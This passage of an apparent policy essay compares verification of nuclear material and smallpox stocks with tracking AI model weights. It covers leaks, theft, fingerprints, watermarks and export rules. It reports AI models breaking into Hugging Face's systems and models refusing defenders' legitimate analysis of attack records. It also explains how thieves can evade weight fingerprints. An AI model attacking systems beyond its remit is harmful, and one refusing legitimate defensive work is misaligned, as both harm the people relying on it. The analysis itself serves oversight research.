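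Albright wrote that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium, but warned that such estimates could be too high because no one wanted to underestimate the stock. In 2008 North Korea declared a total of 30.8 kg of separated plutonium. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says this was well below earlier American estimates.

### Rebuilding South Africa's production history

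South Africa gave inspectors far more help, although for the first sixteen months of inspections it hid that it had built nuclear weapons. Its pilot enrichment plant had produced high enriched uranium between January 1978 and November 1989, and an IAEA team tried to determine how much.

The team's main method was a uranium-235 balance. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium (the feed) into enriched uranium (the product) and a much larger quantity of depleted uranium (the tails). Because enrichment creates no uranium-235, the amount in the product equals the amount in the feed minus the amounts in the tails and the losses.

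When the team tried this, it found an "apparent discrepancy", which it reported in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The plant's staff had measured the enriched uranium well but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the tails, which had little financial value. If the measured concentration of uranium-235 in the tails is wrong by 0.05 percentage points, every 100 tonnes of tails adds an error of 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the tails contained far more uranium-235 than the high enriched uranium did.

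Göttsche cites South African calculations in which doubts about the tails made the amount of uranium-235 in the enriched product uncertain by 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities. South Africa said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of this, which was well within the error but could still have been as large as four significant quantities.

The team also investigated how the plant had run. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared the registers of feed and product with records of which stages had been working and how much electricity the plant had used. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so a secret production run should show up as more electricity use than the declared output could explain. The records were consistent with each other and with the declared production.

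However, the electricity figures began in 1980, so they missed the plant's entire first production run, which made enough high enriched uranium for South Africa's first bomb. Technical problems had ended that run in August 1979, and the plant did not produce enriched uranium again until July 1981. South Africa also withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities, so inspectors could not use them to check those imports.

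In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete. The same report shows how weak such a finding can be. Team members had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where South African officials told them that a building was an air force store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear explosive tests there, and none had taken place, but the site contained two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for such tests.

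### What the 1993 disclosure changed

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. It melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. It also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents, finishing the day before the announcement.

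After the disclosure, inspectors could compare the Atomic Energy Corporation's records of high enriched uranium sent to ARMSCOR, the state arms company, with ARMSCOR's own records. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team concluded that all of this uranium had come back and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. The team could not reach the same conclusion about the natural and depleted uranium that the weapons programme had used, because nobody had recorded those transfers.

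Meanwhile, the team had gone back to the pilot plant's records and examined thousands of them, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. This work greatly reduced the discrepancy. The team also estimated how much high enriched uranium the plant could have made, and in September 1993 it found it "reasonable to conclude" that this amount matched the declaration. It had not yet resolved a discrepancy at a second plant, which had a lower priority because it made only low enriched uranium.

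Accounts differ on how much the disclosure contributed to this result. Heinonen, in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, credits the result to including previously unreported high enriched uranium from the weapons. But the IAEA team found that the amounts matched the initial declaration of 1991, which South Africa made after ARMSCOR had returned the uranium. South Africa had apparently declared the material but not its purpose.

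South Africa had hidden six bombs, so it might have hidden more uranium too, and Göttsche notes that the IAEA could not strictly rule this out in 1993. The IAEA's confidence depended partly on access. By September 1993 it had sent 22 inspection missions, and South Africa had let the team visit every site it asked to see, including some the team had identified itself. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three current and former IAEA safeguards officials, wrote that the work had required South Africa to cooperate widely on disused plants and operating archives.

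Measuring the tails and other waste properly took several more years, after which inspectors said that the high enriched uranium was fully accounted for. According to Heinonen, the agency first concluded in its annual statement for 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Some of that delay was legal, because the agency draws this conclusion only about states that have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and South Africa did not adopt one until 2002.

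### Nuclear archaeology

Inspectors in South Africa relied heavily on documents, which a state can forge. Fetter's *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993) points out that people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent operating history for it, and that anyone with access to computer files could alter them without detection. Fetter proposed checking declarations against physical evidence left by production, a method known as nuclear archaeology.

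In a reactor, the evidence comes from neutrons. Each fission of a uranium-235 atom releases about 2.4 neutrons on average. One splits another atom, about one turns a uranium-238 atom into plutonium, and other materials absorb the remaining 0.4. A reactor designed to make plutonium therefore produces about one gram per day for each megawatt of heat.

Some of the remaining neutrons strike the reactor's permanent parts, such as the graphite blocks around the fuel, and turn impurities there into radioactive isotopes. These isotopes accumulate over the reactor's whole life, and the blocks stay in place even if operators remove the fuel and hide it.

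To estimate its total output, an inspector would take samples from several points in the core and measure how much of an impurity the neutrons had converted. If only a small fraction has changed, then

neutron exposure ≈ (new atoms ÷ original atoms) ÷ capture cross-section

where the capture cross-section is a known measure of how readily an atom of the impurity absorbs a neutron. A computer model of the reactor then converts the exposure at those points into an amount of plutonium.

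The isotope that inspectors measure must have a half-life of at least 100 years, so that little of it decays before they arrive, and it must be practically absent from nature. It also can't be a fission product, because fuel could have contaminated the sample. Fetter found ten isotopes that met all the requirements and recommended calcium-41 and nickel-59 for graphite. Carbon-14 is a poor choice because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from the graphite. Eight parts per million of nitrogen would produce as much carbon-14 as the graphite itself does, and the nitrogen content changes during the reactor's life.

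Laboratories can measure these isotopes to within a few percent. Fetter put the accuracy of the plutonium estimate at about 10%, allowing for uncertainties in the reactor's design, operating record and computer model. That figure assumes that the state supplies genuine details of the design and operation.

A reactor like the one at Yongbyon, with a heat output of about 25 megawatts, would make 7.5 kg of plutonium a year if it ran at full power for 300 days. After ten years the total would be 75 kg, and a 10% error would be almost one significant quantity. Neutron exposure also doesn't show what the neutrons made. Some reactors can use them to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons, and a state could claim that its reactor had made tritium when it had made plutonium.

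Enriching uranium leaves bulky evidence in the form of depleted uranium, or tails. By Fetter's figures, a plant that makes 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium also makes about 1,000 kg of tails. Producing one significant quantity would leave nearly 5 tonnes. A state that hid the weapons-grade uranium would also have to hide the tails, or claim that they came from making reactor fuel.

Fetter suggested testing such a claim by measuring uranium-234, a rare isotope that enrichment removes from the tails along with uranium-235. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10 to 12% higher if the plant made highly enriched uranium rather than low enriched uranium. But the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10%, so inspectors would probably need to know which ore the plant had used.

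These checks are possible because making fissile material leaves residues that are proportional to the amount made and hard to remove completely. A forger therefore has to make the documents agree with the graphite, the waste and the tails. North Korea's declaration did not match what inspectors found in a few wipes and waste samples.

Waste analysis might now reveal more than it did in 1992. Göttsche describes a simulation of waste from two campaigns, 30 and 10 years old, in which measuring several isotopes was enough to distinguish the campaigns and recover each one's age and how heavily the reactor had irradiated the fuel. Britain also let the United States take measurements from one of its reactors in 1994. But Göttsche says most proposed techniques need further testing and expects full development to take at least another decade. They also require access, and a state may have dismantled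 the reactor before inspectors arrive.

Even governments struggle to account fully for the material in their own programmes. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records showed, and it is unclear whether the missing material ever existed. For North Korea, Göttsche uses rough figures of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium. Errors of 10% in the plutonium figure and 20% in the uranium figure would leave inspectors uncertain about enough material for around seven warheads.

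## Smallpox stocks: accounting for something that reproduces

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, is the closest older precedent for a dangerous item that its holder can multiply from a tiny amount. Growing a virus leaves nothing comparable to a reactor's irradiated graphite or an enrichment plant's tails. Between 1975 and 1983, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, tried to find every stock of variola in the world.

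WHO could attempt this because the disease was disappearing. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, but the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. After that, as far as anyone knew, the virus existed only in laboratories.

### Why a count of vials says little

A virus reproduces inside living cells, so a laboratory that has a little of it can grow more. Suppose a freezer holds 100 vials. If a thief takes one, the count falls to 99 and the gap remains for somebody to notice, as with a missing fuel assembly. But if a scientist keeps a droplet from a vial opened for an experiment, the count is still 100. Even a thief who takes a vial can grow a replacement and bring the count back to 100.

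Weighing the virus wouldn't help, because an accountant calculating a MUF would have to enter everything that had grown during the year and would have no independent way to check that figure. There is also no sensible equivalent of the significant quantity. A state with 100 grams of plutonium is a long way from a bomb, whereas a laboratory with any live virus has enough to start growing more. An inspector therefore has to find out whether a laboratory has the virus at all, and a perfect inventory at one laboratory doesn't show whether another has the virus.

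### From 75 laboratories to two

WHO wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories. Its staff also searched an index of medical literature for papers on variola from the previous few decades and wrote to the laboratories that had published them. This search was the closest WHO came to nuclear archaeology, because old papers could reveal a stock that a laboratory had left out of its reply, and the laboratory couldn't remove those papers from libraries.

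The search identified 75 laboratories with the virus, and 57 of them had destroyed or transferred their stocks by July 1977. Some directors reported in good faith that they had no stocks but later found some. In August 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught the disease and died, which persuaded several more European laboratories to give up their stocks. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter of WHO's history of the eradication campaign, puts the number of laboratories still holding the virus at seven in December 1979 and four at the end of 1981.

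South Africa was the last country to give up its stock. Its health authorities feared that political isolation would leave them unable to diagnose a suspected case without their own virus. Keith Dumbell, a British virologist on WHO's advisory committee, gave them fragments of variola DNA that could be used for diagnosis but couldn't reproduce. In December 1983 South Africa's health minister destroyed the country's 177 vials while Dumbell watched. That left two approved repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to VECTOR, a virology centre in Siberia.

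WHO accepted most of this on the word of the people who had held the virus. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) points out that the survey was voluntary, so WHO could not rule out undeclared stocks, whether hidden or unknown to their holders. Hammond's *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (2011), a campaign briefing based on WHO documents, adds that the available records don't distinguish countries that destroyed their virus from countries that sent it elsewhere. An auditor could check a reported shipment against the receiving laboratory's records, but there was usually nothing to check a reported destruction against.

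From 1978 onwards, WHO teams inspected only laboratories known to hold the virus. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, they used a checklist of safety measures. Their job was to judge whether the virus might escape, and they had no mandate to search other buildings for more of it.

WHO had much better evidence that smallpox was no longer spreading. Between 1980 and 1986, its headquarters received 131 reports of suspected cases. Investigators traced 54 to chickenpox, 19 to measles, 16 to skin diseases and 42 to mistakes by news media, and found no smallpox. But they would have found the same thing if a dozen governments had kept the virus, because a vial in a locked freezer infects no one.

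### The cold room in Maryland

WHO learned of two forgotten stocks as early as 1979, in California and Tanzania. A more embarrassing discovery came on 1 July 2014, on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, just outside Washington. A scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had laboratories there, was clearing a shared cold room before a move when he found 12 cardboard boxes at the back that weren't his. They held 327 glass vials, and six had labels identifying them as variola.

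An FDA review (2016) used the vials' labels to date them to between about 1946 and 1964, so some were more than 20 years older than the building. The FDA never established who made them or how they reached the room. The scientist had used the room since 1992 and recalled that it wasn't empty when he started. The agency had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, when the world was consolidating its smallpox stocks, or in 2003, when new federal controls on dangerous pathogens took effect.

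An outside panel found that neither agency had made any one person responsible for the room and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. Staff had seen the boxes but weren't worried by abandoned samples. CDC scientists later found live virus in two of the six vials. The CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

The United States had no evident motive to hide these vials, since it openly kept one of the two approved collections, with hundreds of samples. But its declaration was incomplete for more than three decades. If foreign inspectors had found the same boxes in a country they already distrusted, they would probably have taken them as proof of cheating, and nothing about the vials could have shown otherwise.

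NIH promised to search all its laboratories. Peter Jahrling, a virologist there, doubted this would be enough: "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it," he told Reardon (2014), in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*. Reardon also reports that people who made such finds in the past probably just sterilised the virus. Although this is good for safety, it means nobody can use the number of reported finds to estimate how many stocks remain.

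### A virus rebuilt from its sequence

News in 2017 showed that destroying the last vial of smallpox virus would not necessarily end the problem. In March of that year, an American company, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, announced a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a related virus that scientists had considered extinct for decades. Researchers at the University of Alberta had recreated horsepox from its genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus (Koblentz 2018, *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*).

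Experts had thought this infeasible for viruses of this family, which includes variola, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The result meant that even if an inspector could confirm that every vial had been destroyed, that would not show that the virus was gone for good. The US government and the companies that make DNA to order began considering how to strengthen the screening of customers' orders, which is a control on making the virus rather than on possessing it.

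The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) describes how WHO's advisers had earlier favoured destroying the stocks once laboratories had made satisfactory progress in sequencing the virus's genes, which was supposed to make the live virus unnecessary. After 2017, the sequence also made destruction less final, because the virus might be rebuilt from it.

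Under rules that WHO's advisers issued in 1994, only the two repositories may hold DNA fragments that make up more than 20% of the variola genome, and laboratories that receive fragments may not pass them on. The 20% limit is one of the few numerical thresholds in smallpox control, and it measures how much of the virus's design a laboratory has rather than how much virus. WHO depends on each recipient to keep to the limit, since DNA fragments are as easy to duplicate as the virus.

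The two repositories still have their collections, partly because of concern that others may hold the virus too. In 1995 advisers to the US health and defence departments supported destroying the virus eventually, but wanted to wait for research on drugs and vaccines in case someone used an unregistered stock as a weapon. Others replied that destroying the known stocks would reduce the risk of a release, though not eliminate it. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, endorsed keeping the virus for research, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

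### Containers, people and access

Weighing a virus is not a useful way to account for it, so its custodians track the containers and who has access to them. When a WHO team visited the CDC in May 2017, it examined logbooks and an electronic inventory that automatically records every change. Federal regulators check the inventory once a year. The CDC requires two people to be present for critical steps. The inspectors also selected one transfer of material and reviewed the archived video to see whether staff had followed the written procedure. The team's report calls the inventory system a best practice (WHO, 2018).

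The same report shows how little an inspection covers. The team spent five days at the CDC, including one inspecting the high-containment laboratory and its storage. Only two team members could enter the long-term store. The laboratory had shut down for maintenance, so inspectors could enter areas that are normally hard to reach, but they saw nobody working with the virus.

Even a count of containers depends on the unit. The Institute of Medicine put the CDC's collection at about 450 samples in 1999. More recently the CDC told a WHO committee that it had 360 "non-identical isolates", according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, a forum post that reproduces part of the committee's report. Some of the 450 were duplicates, which a count of distinct strains leaves out, so the difference doesn't mean that 90 samples have vanished.

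American law has different accounting rules for things that reproduce and things that don't. Laboratories that hold regulated toxins (poisons such as ricin) must record the current quantity by weight or volume, and the law exempts holders of very small amounts. Toxins can be accounted for much as plutonium is, because they can't make more of themselves. For viruses and bacteria, there is no exempt amount, and the inventory lists containers, their location, and who removed them and when. The FBI also screens everyone who has access.

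The FDA adopted similar rules for itself after 2014. Departing scientists must hand over or destroy their dangerous samples, one named person is responsible for each storage unit, and any discrepancy triggers a vial-by-vial audit. These rules make it less likely that another box will sit unnoticed for decades. Their main safeguards against a scientist who is authorized to open the vials are cameras and the presence of colleagues.

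WHO has a mandate to inspect both repositories every two years, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. It lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that includes the pandemic. The latest visit there was in November 2025. At the CDC, inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction on their most recent visit, in April and May (WHO, 2026).

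### A weapons treaty without inspectors

States have even less information when they suspect each other of making biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a vaccine company may lawfully grow the same bacterium as a weapons laboratory. The treaty has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

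The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three original sponsors, broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

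The programme included smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet military had produced the virus by the tonne. If so, WHO's inspectors were checking the safety of a declared collection in Moscow while the same government had a far larger undeclared stock. They could not have detected that stock by inspecting the Moscow laboratory's freezers.

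In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts, VEREX, studied 21 possible ways to verify the treaty, from satellite surveillance to taking samples inside plants. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful. Negotiators then worked for more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

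The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat and that visits could expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. In December 2026 the UN secretary-general told member states that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

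Supporters of inspections think the standard in the American argument is too high. Inspectors can help deter a government without finding every vial, because the government also has to worry about defectors, intercepted messages and suspicious purchases. If inspections and these other risks together give a 10% chance of exposure each year, and the years are independent, a programme that runs for ten years has about a 65% chance of being exposed.

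Some evidence supports this view. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq investigated its imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes, far more than its hospitals could use, and couldn't account for about 17 of them. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents. The inspectors had in effect drawn up a material balance for an ingredient that gets used up, rather than for the bacteria themselves. Inspectors can also learn from talking to staff. David Kelly, a British expert who visited VECTOR with an Anglo-American team in 1991, recounted that a technician there told him they were working on smallpox. At the time, the Moscow laboratory was the only one in the Soviet Union with WHO approval to hold the virus.

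Iraq, though, was a defeated country under sanctions, and inspectors still needed four years there, even with powers that few governments would grant voluntarily. Their method also works only for a programme that buys nutrients by the tonne. Inspections and intelligence can plausibly deter a state from building a biological arsenal, but they are much less likely to deter it from keeping a box of vials in case it wants an arsenal later.

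### How a virus differs from a file

A stock of smallpox virus is hard to store and use. It needs cold storage, and anyone who wants to use it needs living cells, a secure laboratory and trained staff, who might catch the disease. One of the CDC's smallpox freezers was out of order for four months in 2021. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) points out that recreating smallpox from old genetic material would take deliberate laboratory work, even with modern techniques.

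A government that hides a virus has to maintain it or accept some risk of losing it. A government that hides a file of model weights has little need to do either, because the file doesn't need to be cultured or kept cold, and spare copies protect against a failed drive. Even so, inspectors can't count on a hidden virus decaying, since two of the vials in Maryland still held live virus after at least 50 years.

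The smallpox campaign had political advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Most of the 75 laboratories had little use for their virus once the disease was gone, and South Africa agreed to destroy its stock after receiving a harmless substitute. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from their models every day. WHO could also rely on doctors to report suspected cases, so an escape from a secret stock would probably have become known within weeks. Someone can run a stolen model for months without giving outsiders any recognisable sign of it.

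A forgotten file is easier to find than a forgotten vial of smallpox. Somebody had to open the cardboard boxes in Maryland by hand, while a program can search every disk on a company's network. Such a search could prevent many honest omissions, provided the company gives the program access to all its disks and nobody has encrypted the file.

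## Leaked and published model weights since 2023

A company can search its own disks for a forgotten model, but not the disks of an unidentified thief. Several developers have lost control of weights since 2023, and how each loss was discovered gives some idea of what inspectors could hope to notice.

### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta said it would grant access case by case, CyberScoop reported. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly the size of a big video game.

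About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the smallest and largest versions. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also sends pieces of it to others, so a company has no central server to shut down. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on the pretext of saving Meta bandwidth. The proposal put the link next to the form researchers were supposed to fill in.

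Meta responded with copyright notices. In March, for example, GitHub took down a project that offered a script for downloading the weights. Such notices can get links and hosted copies removed, but not the copies already on people's computers.

The notices mostly affected people who wanted to follow the rules. Researchers at Stanford University had post-trained LLaMA to follow instructions, and they withheld the weights of the resulting model, Alpaca, while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. The leak mattered little after July, when Meta let the public download a successor, Llama 2.

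### Mistral and Fireworks

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its own servers. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older Mistral model.

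In a more recent case, the thieves didn't publish anything. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other companies, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first public notice, three days later, reported no sign that model data had leaked (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. They reached those machines the next day and ran their own program on them (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

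On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks published a longer account, which said the intruders had also accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) traces this access to the early October breach, which would mean the first notice was mistaken.

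The term "incomplete model" is ambiguous. 杨 takes it to mean unfinished weights, which would be checkpoints from training still under way. A thief could run a checkpoint and train it further. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, uses a word closer to "partial", and part of a weights file may be useless without the rest. Fireworks also doesn't make clear whether the intruders kept copies or only had access to the files.

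### How the losses came to light

Nobody in these cases noticed that any weights were missing. Meta learned of its loss because the leaker published the file. People established what had happened at Mistral from the publication, a resemblance between two models, and the company's admission. At Fireworks, the first clue was misused credentials, and investigators later worked out what the intruders had accessed.

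This fits the expectation that a theft of weights never shows up as a shortfall. But three cases are few, and a list of known leaks can include only those that left some trace. If a thief copied a model in 2024, altered the logs and has run it privately since, nobody would know to add it. As with forgotten smallpox vials, nobody can use the known cases to estimate how many others there are.

Theft of computing time does leave a gap in the accounts. The Fireworks attackers were after money, and the company linked the breaches to a wider crime called LLMjacking, in which hackers take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and of $1 million in total at some organisations. The victims are billed because the thieves use up computing time, whereas copying the weights would have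 added almost nothing to the bill.

Companies' assurances after an incident are also weaker than a closed material balance. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI found a recording device plugged into a conference room television. The FBI arrested an engineer, whom prosecutors charged with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had taken model weights (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). That may well be true, but Fireworks had given a similar assurance a few days earlier and had to report a month later that intruders had reached its customers' models.

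Outsiders can also use a model without authorisation and without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, and a group of outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. According to Fortune (2026), they had been using the model continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them. Anthropic could cut them off because the weights were on servers it controlled, an option Meta did not have with LLaMA.

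### Fingerprints and watermarks

Inspectors who find a suspicious file need to work out whether it is a copy of a known model. They can compare the two files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from every digit in a file, because identical files have the same checksum. But changing a single weight changes the checksum completely, so a thief can defeat this test in seconds.

A fingerprint relies on properties that are harder to change. Developers start training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights. Post-training usually changes the weights only slightly. If the weights in two files are closely correlated, one model almost certainly descends from the other.

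A thief can disguise a stolen weight file by reordering the units within each layer of the network. The model still gives the same answers if the connections are rearranged to match, and just ten units can be put in about 3.6 million orders. Better fingerprints for identifying copies therefore compare quantities that don't depend on the order.

A watermark is a mark that the developer adds on purpose. In one common design, the developer chooses 128 secret lists of random numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₈, each as long as the list of weights w that will carry the mark. During training, the developer nudges the weights so that the rule

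bit j = 1 if xⱼ · w > 0, and otherwise 0

produces a chosen message of 128 ones and zeros. The dot means multiplying each secret number by the corresponding weight and adding up the results.

To test a suspect file, the developer repeats the calculation and counts how many bits match. An unrelated model would match about 64 by luck, and the chance of it matching 100 or more is less than one in ten billion. A file with 100 matches is almost certainly a copy, even if later training has changed some of the bits.

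Developers can also train a model to give an odd reply to a secret prompt, then test a suspect model for that reply through a chat window, without seeing its weights. A thief who suspects this may be able to train the reply away. If each customer gets a copy with a different mark, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked. Meta gave all its approved researchers the same LLaMA files, so it couldn't identify the leaker from the files.

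All these tests need the suspect model's file, or at least its answers. An inspector who has a fingerprint for every declared model still can't detect a copy on a drive in a safe. A government that trains a model in secret has no reason to watermark it or register its fingerprint, so an inspector who found that model could say only that it matched no declared model.

Fingerprints in weights also miss distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model has its own weights, which needn't resemble the original's, so developers have to look for distillation in their records of who requested what. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had distilled the leading American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Zhou's *Washington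 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic described large volumes of requests designed to extract its models' reasoning.

### Weights as an export

Governments already license exports of missile parts and encryption equipment, and in January 2025 the United States tried to do the same for model weights. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

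The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not export controlled weights to the third tier. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the first tier could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting.

Open-weight models were exempt because US export law doesn't cover technology that its owner has published. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every closed model below that figure would have become exempt, including some that had needed a licence until then.

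The rule had a similar sliding limit for models that companies built by further training an open-weight model. It covered them only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a quarter of the computation used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. In the example, the limit would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It makes sense to stop guarding a model once anyone can download a better one, but the exemption also gave some developers a reason to publish their weights, even though the rule was meant to limit who had them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries in the middle tier could use open-source development as an "escape hatch", since models trained on American chips were exempt from the control if their developers published them.

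On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights.

The administration later went further in one case by treating the use of models on Anthropic's servers as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

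By August the US government also had a voluntary review of new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. As in 2025, the strictest scrutiny applied to models whose weights someone still controlled. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review arrangement a de facto licensing system.

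Washington discussed banning open-weight models through the summer and autumn, but had not banned Chinese ones by mid-October. In place of a ban, Zhou describes a mix of limits on government purchasing, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban. American courts might also object to one. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should protect speech either way.

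### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of openness have a good deal of evidence. *Runaway LLaMA* argued in 2023 that wide access lets people do valuable scientific and commercial work, and that earlier open models had done far more good than harm "so far".

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company's staff tried to analyse the records of the attack, Anthropic's models refused to help. James (2026) reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that the staff then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Closed models often refuse requests that involve attacks, and they can't easily tell a defender from an attacker. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI at the time.

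Users can also rely on keeping access to a downloaded model, which they can't with a hosted one. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight because of an order addressed to Anthropic. Nobody could have cut off a company running GLM 5.2 on its own machines this way. This is a strong reason for a government worried about depending on American firms to prefer open weights.

Anthropic keeps its best models closed, but in July it and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports.

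The main argument against publishing a model is that a developer who later finds that it is dangerous can't withdraw or fix the copies already in circulation. The good record of past releases is decent evidence about similar models, but much weaker evidence about one with new abilities. The harms that *Runaway LLaMA* weighed were spam, scams and propaganda, while the models of 2026 can break into a company's network.

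### One holder, a few, or everyone

Who has the weights matters most for a treaty. The developer may be the only holder, a few unknown people may also have a copy, or the model may be public. Once the weights have spread beyond the developer, there is no reliable way to reverse this.

A treaty can require the most of a developer when no one else holds the model's weights. After the July attack, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal prototype that had taken part, according to Fortune (2026). Encryption helps because a copied file is useless without the key, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that it encrypted every copy. A treaty could require the developer to show inspectors which machines hold the weights and who has accessed them, and to limit how much data can leave those machines. It could also cap the number of organisations that receive the weights,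 since each one adds disks and staff to check.

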